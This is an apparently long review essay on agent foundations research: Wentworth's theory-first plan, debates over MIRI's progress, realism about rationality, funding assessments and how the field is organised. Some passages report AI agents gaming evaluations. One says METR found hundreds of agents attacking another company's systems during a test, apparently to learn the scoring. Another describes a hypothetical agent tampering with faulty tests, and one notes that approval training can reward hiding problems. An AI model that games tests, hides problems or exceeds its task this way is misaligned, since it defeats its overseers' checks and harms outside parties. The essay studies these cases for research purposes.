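When this quantity is zero, the two signals are independent, so no analysis of the leaked signal can improve an eavesdropper's guess about the internal one. Wentworth wants definitions for alignment that hold up equally well when a capable system searches for ways around them. But even a perfect definition protects only what engineers apply it to, so a device that leaks nothing by radio might still leak secrets through its power consumption.

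### Theory before trial and error

Many engineers prefer to build something, see how it fails and improve it. Wentworth (2025) replies in that year's update of *The Plan* that this works well in exactly the fields that already have a solid theory, because the theory greatly narrows the search. Mechanical engineers have Newton's laws, electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations and chemical engineers have the periodic table.

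Suppose a machine has 20 parts and each part has 10 possible designs. There are then 10²⁰ possible machines, far too many to test. If a theory predicts how the whole will behave from the properties of its parts, engineers can test the 200 part designs separately and calculate the rest. This is how they can often build a new kind of bridge that stands up the first time. *The Plan* of 2023 imagines engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. They would finish sooner by studying materials and the strength of beams than by building ever taller towers.

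Trial and error also fails when nobody notices the error. Wentworth argues that developers will fix the problems they can detect in the ordinary course of their work, so safety researchers contribute most by working on the problems developers miss. Training an AI system on human approval can make problems harder to notice, because the system earns approval for hiding a problem as well as for solving it. He adds that in a field without good theory, people usually aren't measuring what they think they are.

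But engineering has sometimes come before theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, partly to explain them. Wentworth himself notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. Modern AI is the hardest case for his view, because engineers have made neural networks far more capable largely by trial and error. He answers that networks learn useful concepts on their own during training, but that people cannot see those concepts. This narrows his claim in a plausible way. Engineers can improve a system by trial and error when they can measure what they want, such as a test score, but they cannot yet measure whether a system has the goals they intended.

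Wentworth's argument supports combining theory with experiments. His engineers of 1600 spend most of their time testing materials. He and his colleague David Lorell test their mathematics on small simulations and an image-generating network, and he expects most of the work to go into making the theory apply in practice. Altair's historical examples fit this approach better than they fit his own. He notes that nuclear physicists got the first reactors and bombs mostly right at the first attempt. But they had already spent years measuring how neutrons behave in different materials, and Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction before building one that could.

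In 2021, Wentworth expected the field to acquire a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years, and gave his whole plan a better than even chance of working in time. Progress has been slower than he forecast. At the end of 2025, he described natural latents, his mathematical account of shared abstractions, as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far, and wrote that he and Lorell did not yet know what the next one would look like. He had said he would change strategy only if powerful AI seemed 18 to 24 months away, because he thought he would need that long to assemble something from whatever theory existed by then.

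### How much the slow progress proves

Defenders of the approach can reply that hardly anyone has tried it. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, 2023), Matt MacDermott says he works in the field because most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people do not want, and existing formal models of agency are not much help in understanding or preventing this. He thinks better models are within reach, mainly because so few person-hours have gone into looking for them. Agency seems to him likely to have a neat mathematical description, and researchers have gathered little evidence that it lacks one.

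Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, estimates that MIRI had about four publicly active agent foundations researchers on average over the decade before 2021, or some 40 researcher-years. Their failure to find a neat theory is evidence that none exists, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a neat theory exists. The failure lowers that probability to 44% if 40 researcher-years had a one-in-five chance of finding an existing theory, and to 17% if they had a four-in-five chance.

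MacDermott's point therefore makes the failure weak evidence against a theory, without providing any evidence for one. The figure also depends on whom one counts. Economists, logicians and philosophers were studying rational choice long before MIRI existed. MacDermott could answer that they were not trying to predict the behaviour of artificial agents, but they may already have made some of the easiest discoveries about agency.

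Wentworth discounted MIRI's slow progress for a different reason. He thought its researchers had mostly asked how to build an AI system with particular guarantees rather than what agency is in general. For example, to study agents that build copies of themselves, they asked what one proof system can prove about its successor. Wentworth would treat the same problem as a simple model of evolution, add small copying errors, and compare the results with real organisms.

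Garrabrant disagreed in a reply to him. He divides MIRI's work into three periods, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky until 2013, by Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and by himself from 2017. The people changed almost completely each time, but he believes all three groups were aiming at a general understanding of agency, and that Wentworth, who was in none of them, is too. He thinks they arrived at this aim independently, because agency is a natural subject that people find when they look in this direction.

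This would be some evidence that the subject is real if the groups had been independent, but they worked for the same institute, had the same fears about AI, and could read their predecessors' work. *Embedded Agency* was largely a reworking of the 2014 agenda, and Garrabrant says he wrote it by looking for the reason someone would care about those topics. He believes he uncovered a pattern that was already there, though an outsider could just as easily conclude that he inherited it from his predecessors.

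The MIRI groups also agreed on much less than Church, Gödel and Turing, whose definitions could be proved equivalent. The groups converged only on a topic, and people can converge on a topic that has no theory behind it. Babylonian and Maya priests, for example, independently looked for omens in the movements of Venus.

Garrabrant's argument makes it harder to show that the field is cumulative. The more independently the groups worked, the stronger the evidence that they found a real subject, but the weaker the evidence that they built on one another's results. Kleene and Turing avoided this problem by proving that the definitions of computability were equivalent, so a theorem about one held for the others. To show that MIRI's work is cumulative, someone would have to point to theorems that one group proved and a later group used. Garrabrant says that reflection, embeddedness and abstraction,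 the successive themes of the research, all flow together in his head, but that doesn't show that later results used earlier ones.

The argument also weakens the excuse that MIRI was working on the wrong problem. Garrabrant told Wentworth to give MIRI's lack of progress at least as much weight as if its researchers had spent half as long on Wentworth's own problem, and Wentworth agreed. By Garrabrant's estimate of MIRI's staff, that makes at least 20 researcher-years without a general theory.

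### Are the famous successes a fair sample?

Computation, information and relativity may be misleading examples, because people remember the abstractions that succeeded. A reader of Altair's post argues that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, even most of what experts find elegant or natural. For every short, elegant set of rules that describes the world, there are infinitely many that do not. The theory of computation may be a rare case in which an everyday idea turned out to have a neat formal definition. If so, Altair needs to show that agency is like computation and not like the many ideas that nobody has managed to formalise well, but he assumes this when he makes the comparison.

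Another reader replied with a longer list of successes, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, and Claude Shannon's theory of information. Most experiments are forgotten too, so the failure rate alone cannot rule out either approach. The reader also argued that a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth, and that concepts from this kind of thinking account for a very large share of scientific progress.

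The arithmetic supports that reply up to a point. If a method succeeds once in a hundred attempts and a success has a value of 1,000, its expected value is 10 per attempt, twice that of a method that succeeds half the time with a value of 10. This is a good reason to pay some people to look for a theory of agency, but not a reason to believe any particular theory they produce. The calculation also assumes that people can recognise the one success among the 99 failures. The equivalence proofs and Turing's clerk made this possible for computation, but critics of agent foundations demand experiments largely because they doubt it is possible for agency.

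Recognition, when it comes, can take a long time. Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961, and physicists first tested it directly in 2012. In 2021, Wentworth's median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years.

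## The case that agency has no neat theory, or none without experiment

Critics of agent foundations make two objections that are easy to confuse, though a person can accept either one without the other. Some doubt that agency has an exact theory. Others think it may have one but doubt that anyone can find it by mathematics alone, because proofs don't show which of many possible definitions fits real agents.

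### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. He used it for a mindset, common among people close to MIRI, in which intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly an organism's success at surviving and reproducing. Biology makes little sense without the concept, but no biologist can calculate an organism's fitness from a short formula, because the calculation would need something close to a full description of its body, genes and surroundings.

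People with this mindset expect to find an ideal decision theory and a simple framework that describes intelligence in general. Ngo doubted this but did not claim that they were certainly wrong. His main reason was that human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone has built. He considered the reply that people cope with many tasks evolution never prepared them for, which might point to a general principle. He answered that an animal can also thrive in a new habitat without its fitness becoming any easier to formalise.

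The disagreement matters most when people reason about minds much smarter than their own. Treating a person as having consistent beliefs and goals works well in everyday life. Extending this model to a far more intelligent agent might be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, which goes wrong only in extreme cases. Or it might be like cavemen using what they know about throwing rocks to reason about outer space. Ngo later described the core question as how much people can learn about the AI systems they need to worry about by studying the limiting case of unlimited intelligence.

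The comparison with fitness is less damaging to agent foundations than it looks, because fitness does have an exact theory in one respect. Suppose a large population contains two variants, A and B, that reproduce by copying themselves, and p is the share of A. If their fitnesses are w_A and w_B, the share of A in the next generation is:

p′ = p × w_A / [p × w_A + (1 − p) × w_B]

If variant A leaves 10% more offspring than variant B, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If A starts at 1% of the population, it becomes the majority after 49 generations. The law is exact, but biologists have to get the figure of 10% by counting organisms. The expected utility formula might work in the same way. It would give exact answers to anyone who knew an agent's utilities, but there would be no simple formula for the utilities, so someone would have to measure them.

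Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, replied similarly. He thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that his reasons for studying it hardly depended on which one it resembled. Evolution explains why animals have so much in common, and Demski wanted an equally good explanation of what agents have in common, even if its central concepts turned out to be as untidy as fitness.

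Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who doubted MIRI's approach, answered that engineers can't build much on untidy concepts. A programmer adding two numbers in Python never has to think about how the processor stores them. Complicated machines rest on many layers that hide details in this way, so each layer has to be extremely reliable. If a machine has 20 layers and each independently works 99.9% of the time, it works 98% of the time. At 90% per layer, it works only 12% of the time. Shah accepted that evolutionary reasoning explains things close to it, such as why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would do better to study animals that have taken them.

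Demski pointed out that biologists have built on fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also thought Shah had chosen the wrong standard, because people who secure computer systems look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. This is a good answer to the demand for precise predictions, but somebody still has to check that the assumptions hold for a particular trained network, which a proof about idealised agents can't establish.

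Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI's, wrote in 2019 that one purpose of studying decision theory was to find out whether realism about rationality is true. He did not expect this work to produce a specification for programming a superintelligent AI.

Another reader, Villiam, defended the search for simple laws with a story about early astronomers. Some insist that the planets must move in circles, and others that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the laws of planetary motion, while the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to formalise, and that astronomers could only watch them. Investors who want to know why start-ups succeed, he argued, can make progress by trying things, while a theorist of start-ups might spend years refining equations based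 on unjustified simplifications.

Ngo has since changed his mind. In a 2025 comment on Altair's *Agent Foundations*, he wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no argument for the change, so his comment is weak evidence that agency has a neat theory. But his current position shows that the two objections are separate, because he expects general principles and wants data to help find them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, and concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

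### What the two sides disagree about

MIRI's critics and defenders often discussed its work under the name "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Two years earlier, Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, had tried to find the point on which the dispute turns. Rice reduced the claim that this work should be the top priority in alignment research to a logical formula:

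A and (B or (C and D) or E)

- A: work on aligning machine learning systems directly is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AI.
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: a precise theory would help to align AI.
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent they are given.

Ngo's argument about fitness counts against C and E, but not against B. So someone who is sure that agency is messy can still put this research first if A and B are true, and someone who is sure that it has a neat theory can give the research low priority if A is false and engineers can make AI safe in other ways. The statements by MIRI researchers that Rice collected often suggest B, because the researchers wanted to be less confused about reasoning and did not always say that the result had to be exact.

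C and E are easy to confuse, but a theory might let people build one agent they understand without telling them much about a neural network that somebody else has trained. Rice doubted that MIRI's supporters were aiming for E, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that people could not expect to have it when advanced AI was new. John Wentworth, however, replied that he is mainly working towards a theory of this kind and expects the problem to be solvable. An argument against E therefore counts against Wentworth's plan but not against MIRI's.

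David Manheim objected to Rice and Shah's use of the word "precise". Every simplification loses some accuracy, he argued, and a good theory lets people calculate how much. A physicist can use Newton's formula for the momentum of a car travelling at 30 metres per second because relativity shows that the error is only about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can't calculate how much error this causes in a forecast for a whole market. Manheim's standard suits agent foundations, whose idealised agents differ from real ones in known ways. To meet it, researchers would have to prove how much a result changes when, for example, the agent has limited time to think.

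### The assessments of 2016 and 2017

Funders had to judge this work before anyone had settled such questions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review recent MIRI papers, and it published anonymised reviews of three of them. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It likened the output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI's researchers valued the agenda much more highly and continued to pursue it.

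Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 that year. In 2017 it promised a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's new work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. One strong result changed the funder's opinion within about a year, so the earlier verdict is a poor guide to the whole field today. The academics were also better able to judge whether a theorem was new or difficult than whether it would eventually make an AI system safer.

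Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, published his own assessment in 2017, and his doubts correspond to D in Rice's formula. He pointed out that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data, were very similar in kind to MIRI's work but did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He thought a finished theory might likewise demand too much of any practical system. This worry applies even if agency turns out to be as tidy as momentum.

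### Why proofs cannot choose the definition

The longest reply to Altair's August 2025 post came from an anonymous reader and is mostly about the need for tests. The reader argues that without tests, a theorist cannot tell a model that captures what matters about a complicated system from the many similar-looking models that do not.

The history of momentum supports this, although momentum is the standard example of an easily formalised concept. In 1644 René Descartes claimed that the total "quantity of motion" in the world, size multiplied by speed, never changes. From this he derived seven rules for collisions, most of which are wrong. His mistake was to ignore direction. If two one-kilogram lumps of clay meet head-on at one metre per second and stick together, they stop. By Descartes's definition, the quantity of motion falls from 2 to 0. If motion to the left counts as negative, the total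 is 1 − 1 = 0 before the collision and 0 after it, as the modern law requires. Descartes wrote that he would trust his reasoning over his senses if experience seemed to contradict the rules.

Altair could fairly answer that Christiaan Huygens corrected the rules largely by thinking. Huygens imagined a collision on a moving boat and worked out how it would look to someone on the bank. But he started from an assumption about how two equal balls rebound, which he would hardly have trusted if he had never seen balls collide. Altair believes that people have seen enough of agents to make similar assumptions safely. The anonymous reader doubts this, because it is unclear how far the systems people want to align behave like agents. Humans behave like agents in some respects and not in others. A woman may plan her career carefully for years and still pick up her phone every few minutes without wanting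 to. The reader thinks that finding out which parts of a mind are agent-like is perhaps the field's most important task, and that it requires new data.

The reader also rejects Altair's claim that agent foundations differs from science because it studies something that does not exist yet. Nobody has found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but physicists looking for one test their ideas on existing superconductors. People who study agents can likewise test their ideas on humans and current AI models. The reader argues that a theory that doesn't apply to either may not apply to the first powerful AI systems, which even Nate Soares of MIRI expects to be a tangle of improvised parts with no clearly separate goal.

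Experiments can also show theorists what needs explaining. Mateusz Bagiński, another participant in the discussion, gives the example of Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use rises roughly with its mass to the power of three quarters. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found the pattern in measurements in the 1930s. In 1997 Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it mathematically from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch. Bagiński accepts that agency might turn out like computation, but thinks it might instead resemble other complex systems, where people can prove some neat results and have to simulate or observe the rest.

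*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) proposes a way to combine theory and experiment. Researchers would deliberately create dangerous behaviour such as deception in small, contained models, measure it, and use the results to develop a theory general enough to cover more capable systems. Altair's critics can therefore share his goal of a theory that people can trust before they build the powerful system, but start by collecting evidence.

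### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, another critic in the same discussion, compared agent foundations with string theory. String theorists study distances and energies far too extreme for any experiment, and Showell thought that agent foundations researchers had likewise put their work beyond the reach of experiment by choosing to study idealised superintelligent systems. In his view, both groups use what they can observe mainly as a target to fit their models to.

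Altair replied that he wants a theory of agency in general. Showell said he had been describing the method, not the goal, and asked for a prediction about a current system. Altair did not offer one. He said that reasoning about idealised superintelligence was not his method either, and that most of the work of Garrabrant, Demski, Wentworth and others did not use it.

On this point, the comparison is too favorable to agent foundations. Mitchell Porter explained in the same thread that many versions of string theory contain the known particles, usually along with others that nobody has seen. The test is whether a version gives the right masses and forces, which are hard to calculate, although physicists are getting better at it. String theorists know which numbers to match, but researchers in agent foundations have no agreed list of measurements that a theory of agency should reproduce.

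Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of universal agents, predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs, the task that Solomonoff induction performs ideally. He reported that they apparently are. He also cited Peter Bloem's finding that first training a model on a similar artificial task makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. A good general predictor should do fairly well on most kinds of sequence, so the result does not specifically support Solomonoff's theory. But it does count against the claim that the field's ideas never bear on existing systems, and it weakens Dewey's example.

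### Is "empirical grounding" a coherent demand?

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts from June 2026, Fernand0 rejects continuing agent foundations with more experiments as a "meaningless valley of compromise" and argues that only two positions make sense. The first is that agency is like computability, and a successful theory of it will be a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. Experiments would not improve such a theory, just as building computers did not improve the theory of computability. The second is that there is no such theory, because the question of agency may be meaningless, dissolve into several other questions, or make sense only as part of some larger theory. In that case, Fernand0 argues, people should do experiments on whatever is left and stop calling it agent foundations.

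*Bunk in AF*, a companion post, explains why the compromise sounds reasonable. Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't, agree that much of the work is worthless and that experiments could rescue some of it. Alice thinks failed attempts are normal in a young field, and would be happy for some to leave the field and become useful empirical research. Bob thinks the failures show that there is no field, and wants to save the useful parts by turning them into something else. They agree for opposite reasons, so their agreement doesn't show that either wants agent foundations to become more empirical.

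This is a good account of how people misunderstand each other, but the dilemma is false. In many sciences, theorists and experimenters are different people with different training, and the theory is neither self-contained nor imaginary. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how fitness changes a population, is a useful comparison because fitness, its central concept, was Ngo's example of a messy one. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane calculated from the rapid spread of dark peppered moths in industrial England that dark moths must be leaving about 50% more offspring than pale ones. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths into sooty woods and found that the dark ones did survive better there.

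Measurements also changed what the theorists worked on. In the 1960s, biologists compared proteins from different species and found that changes had built up faster than natural selection could easily explain. In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most of these changes spread by chance and make no difference to fitness. Theorists have studied such models ever since. Experiments could not refute the older theorems, which followed from their assumptions, but the data showed that those assumptions did not fit much of what happens in cells.

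Even theorists of computation have learned from physics. Complexity theorists study BQP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer could solve efficiently with a small chance of error. They defined it because physicists had discovered that matter obeys quantum mechanics. Mathematicians could have defined it a century earlier, but they would have had no reason to choose that definition over countless others.

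Fernand0 anticipates part of this reply and accepts that experiments may help people decide which parts of a theory are worth pursuing, but places that decision outside agent foundations proper. The argument is then only about where the field ends, which doesn't affect whether theorists of agency should work with experimenters, the question a funder would ask. Fernand0 also defines a paradigm as a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. By that definition physics has never had one, although Kuhn took most of his examples from physics.

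The dilemma is still a useful warning against leaving "more grounding" vague. An experiment cannot make a proof about an idealised agent more valid, but it can check whether an assumption is true of a trained network, or which of two definitions better predicts the network's behaviour.

### Whether today's AI agents can serve as test cases

Whether anyone can run such checks depends on whether existing AI models display what Altair is trying to understand. In August 2025 he assumed that they do not. This was easier to defend when most people knew AI as something that answered questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since found that the strongest AI agents can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. It also reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company's systems during a test, apparently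 to learn how the test was scored.

Agents that break into a computer system to get information they find useful look like a case of the power-seeking that Altair wants a theory to explain. He could reply that people gave these agents their tasks, that the agents may have no lasting goals of their own, and that he cares about systems that pursue one goal far more effectively. All of that may be true, but a theory of agency should help determine whether a system has lasting goals, and borderline cases are good tests of a definition. Altair's list of test cases includes a bottle cap, and a long-running AI agent is surely as relevant.

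Suppose researchers want to know whether a programming agent is trying to write software that works or only to pass the tests it is given. Both aims lead to the same behaviour on most tasks, so the researchers set tasks in which a faulty test rejects correct software. They assume that an agent with the first aim would tamper with the test 10% of the time, and an agent with the second aim 60% of the time. If both aims seemed equally likely at the start and the agent tampers in all three independent trials, the odds are 6³, or 216 to 1, that its aim is only to pass the tests. The weak point is the two percentages, which the researchers had to guess and which a working theory of goals would supply.

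Few people seem to be trying anything like this with the field's own tools. In the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a critical post from 2026, one commenter describes giving a talk at a university in Tokyo in which they said that agent foundations had not caught up with deep learning. The field's mathematics is supposed to apply to any agent, so researchers should be able to test whether a language model's beliefs change as logical induction or a rival theory describes. According to the commenter, in most existing papers researchers just ask a model what it would choose in a philosophers' thought experiment. The answer shows what the model writes about decisions, which may have little to do with how it makes them. Another participant suggests starting with a DeepSeek model, because the company has published so much about how its models work.

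Other people in that discussion think this would be a distraction. One argues that nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence before it exists, and that it is better to spend decades on a hard problem that matters than to solve easy ones that probably don't. A capable AI system might also invent an entirely new kind of AI, and experiments on language models would reveal little about it. Somebody else replies that future systems will depend heavily on the ones people are building now, and that researchers should try to learn which kinds of mind are likely before they prove theorems about all of them.

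A failed test would be more informative than a successful one. If a theory meant to cover every agent fails on a current AI agent, its supporters have to change it or say which agents it leaves out. If it succeeds, it may still fail on a much more capable system, so the doubts about superintelligence are a reason to distrust good results but not to avoid the test. Altair's fear of experiments on powerful systems has become more reasonable, because the agents that METR described attacked a real company during what was meant to be a contained evaluation. Researchers can avoid most of that danger by using weaker models whose inner workings they can examine, and a general theory of agency ought to apply to those too.

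## The case for many approaches, and how the field is organised

Altair and his critics disagree about how to find a theory of agency, but most of them want the field to end up with one. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who studies how the field produces knowledge, thinks it is too early to choose. He sums up the aim of alignment as "Make AIs well-behaved" and divides the research into three parts: working out what "AIs" refers to, working out what "well-behaved" means, and trying to solve the problem that these answers define.

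Shimi considers creating a single paradigm by organising all research around one abstraction, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. He accepts that this might work. But a field's first paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later researchers consider fundamental, and replacing it takes decades at best, by which time powerful AI may already have arrived.

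Alternatively, researchers could agree now on what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean and all work from those definitions. If everyone assumed that dangerous systems will be neural networks trained much as today's are, they could state many problems exactly. But nobody knows enough yet about what "well-behaved" should mean, and the field would have no place for people who study that question. The others could solve many well-defined problems and later find that they were the wrong ones.

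Shimi would let several paradigms coexist, as long as people state their assumptions. The MIRI paper on logical induction, for instance, sets a standard for reasoning about unproved statements and gives an algorithm that meets it, so a reader can accept the standard and still want a different algorithm. Shimi's scheme is meant to show how research fits together, but he found no clear place in it for Wentworth's research on abstraction.

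One reader replied that the scheme was itself an attempt to give the field a paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed. Another doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm soon, and Shimi said he had met the idea only in private conversations. A third defended variety with an example from programming. Loops and recursion, in which a function calls itself, can do the same things, but it would be tiresome if people who preferred loops always had to describe them as recursion. But programmers can work with both because they know how to translate one into the other. Most theories of agency have no such translation, so it is harder to work with several of them.

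### Different methods, the same questions

Nora Ammann made a more positive case for variety in her 2023 discussion with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott. She argued that every scientific model leaves out detail and that agency seems especially messy, so nobody knows in advance which details are safe to ignore. She wants researchers to draw on many fields and methods but share a narrow set of leading questions, so that they could "triangulate" agency by studying it from several sides.

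A surveyor can locate a distant tower from two bearings only if she knows how far apart the two viewpoints are. Likewise, economists and biologists can correct each other's accounts of agency only if somebody can relate their terms. Ammann accepts this condition and wants people to create and maintain places where those with different approaches can meet. She has also seen newcomers become so absorbed in puzzles about agency that they never connect their work to the risks from AI.

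Gietelink Oldenziel puts more weight on specialisation. He thinks much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that spend years building up very specific knowledge. Outsiders find such a group hard to judge, because it may have solved subproblems A, B and C but not D, and so have no answer to the question everyone else cares about. Many other groups claim expertise they don't have, and he estimates that at least 90% of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad. Because a few pockets are worth so much, he thinks alignment should copy venture capitalists and make a wide range of very specific bets.

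If twenty independent research approaches each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But approaches to agent foundations are not fully independent. If all twenty assume that agency has a neat theory and it has none, they all fail. Start-up investors can judge success by whether a company makes money, but someone who funds research on agency has to ask specialists, and the specialists who understand an approach best are usually the ones working on it.

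MacDermott suggested finding more kinds of specialist by reversing the approach of MATS, a well-known training programme that pairs junior researchers with established alignment researchers. Junior people who know the alignment literature would work as assistants to senior academics in fields such as complexity science and information theory. An outsider working alone might build a whole research programme on a mistake that anyone who knows that literature would catch, such as assuming that an AI system will adopt whatever goal its trainers reward. Gietelink Oldenziel added that academics have to believe a problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years mastering, and that money doesn't persuade them.

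### What variety costs

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, shows how far the field's mathematical languages have diverged. It lists natural abstractions and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda under the same heading because both aim to translate between an AI system's concepts and people's, but natural abstractions relies mainly on information theory and Kosoy's agenda on the theory of learning. A third agenda, "high-actuation spaces", uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to infer a system's goals without first deciding how the system represents them. Few people can read all three well enough to say whether a result in one solves a problem in another.

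A researcher who wants to explain how groups of agents form larger agents described facing the same difficulty. They had found at least six fairly deep mathematical frameworks for the subject and did not know which to learn properly. They also joked that anyone who studies category theory deeply stops making sense to about 95% of the population.

Separate languages make it easy to repeat work. Gietelink Oldenziel complains that promising newcomers to alignment waste much of their energy redoing existing work, but this is likely under his own model, because outsiders who can't follow a pocket's work can't find out what it has already tried. Variety can also leave every alternative too small to get started. In a discussion of how new paradigms form, one participant pointed out that people who reject the prevailing approach often want to go in many different directions, so none of them attracts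 enough people.

### How researchers decide what counts as progress

Researchers who use different methods can still build on one another's work if they agree about which results are good. Two members of the team that runs LessWrong discussed this in a dialogue about paradigms. One used to think that alignment needed to acquire a paradigm, but now wanted a field that could form one, notice when it was failing and build another. This speaker also thought that choosing a good paradigm was at least half the work. The other doubted that anyone could steer a field towards the right paradigm, since individuals choose what to study, and journals, conferences and social networks affect which ideas spread.

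The first speaker argued that people's efforts build on each other only if they agree on what counts as progress, and that writing results down and making them easy to find isn't enough. In alignment, where nobody has built a superintelligent system and shown that it is safe, the speaker thinks this agreement comes from "eigen-evaluation", in which people trust the judgement of researchers whom other trusted researchers respect. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way, by counting links from important pages more heavily.

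A small example shows how this works. Suppose Ann divides her praise equally between Ben and Cara, who both praise only Ann. Let each person's standing (a, b and c) be the praise they receive, weighted by the standing of whoever gives it:

a = b + c
b = a/2
c = a/2

Ann has 50% of the total, and Ben and Cara have 25% each. If Cara decides that Ben is the better researcher and praises only him, the equations become a = b, b = a/2 + c and c = a/2, which give Ann and Ben 40% each and Cara 20%. Ben's standing rises from 25% to 40% although he has published nothing new. The equations are the same whether Cara has discovered something valuable in his work or is following a fashion.

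Isolated schools are a worse problem. If the members of two schools praise only their own colleagues, the equations can rank people within each school but can't compare the schools. PageRank makes the comparison possible by giving every page a small fixed amount of credit, but then an isolated school's share of the total standing equals its share of the people, whatever it has proved. A school with 30 of a field's 40 researchers gets 75% of the standing.

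The second speaker worried that explicit scores would make this worse, because people could game them or follow the crowd. The first replied that no research community has direct access to reality, so its members always depend on one another's judgement. That is true, but in some fields an experiment or a proof can force people to change their minds. The first speaker also suggested giving people tokens to spend on reviews that take 10 to 15 hours each, and starting a journal whose editors select the best alignment research. These ideas seem more promising than a score, since a careful reviewer can find an error in a famous person's argument.

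Another LessWrong commenter thinks a group agrees most easily when someone solves a problem everyone already recognised. People with very different ideas about why a machine won't run can all see when someone gets it running. The commenter treats the Church–Turing thesis as a rare exception, in which the shared problem was confusion and one idea cleared it up for everyone at once. Altair hopes for another such exception.

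Researchers who disagree about an agenda's chances could still usefully agree on whether it would help to align powerful AI if it succeeded. A newcomer to alignment proposed that they try to do this for each agenda, and gave Stuart Armstrong's objection to learning people's values from their behaviour as an example of how to investigate the question. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person with one set of goals and a perfectly irrational person with the opposite goals, so inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how rational people are. Researchers from other schools can use this result even if they share none of Armstrong's other interests.

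One reader of the LessWrong dialogue suggested a way to test whether the field's judgements reflect the real value of research. Researchers would list the results from several years ago that they now consider most important, then check how highly people rated them at the time, using forum votes and citations as rough measures. LessWrong already has some of this data, because its members vote on posts when they appear and again in an annual review of older ones.

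High agreement between the two ratings would be hard to interpret, because a result that is popular early attracts readers who later cite it. Results that people ignored at first and later used in proofs would be more informative, and looking for these is the first of the five checks on whether research accumulates. The test might also have too little data. The reader who proposed it could think of relatively few examples of progress on alignment, and named only Alex Turner's work on why many different goals lead to power-seeking and Armstrong's on agents that are indifferent to changes in their values. The reader doubted that leading researchers would agree even on which of them were good.

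### Who does the work and where they publish

MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team. It closed the team in 2024, after deciding to concentrate on policy and on warning the public about AI. Some of its former researchers have continued elsewhere. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the field after this change, and its entries for theoretical work include both Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who had worked at MIRI, alongside Altair and several people connected with his group, Dovetail. The survey gives these figures for 2025, with two large areas of research on neural networks for comparison:

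| Line of research | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (narrow sense) | 10 | no estimate |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Tiling agents (how an agent can trust its successors) | 4 | 1–10 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts) | 44 | 50–100 |
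| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 33 | 100–200 |

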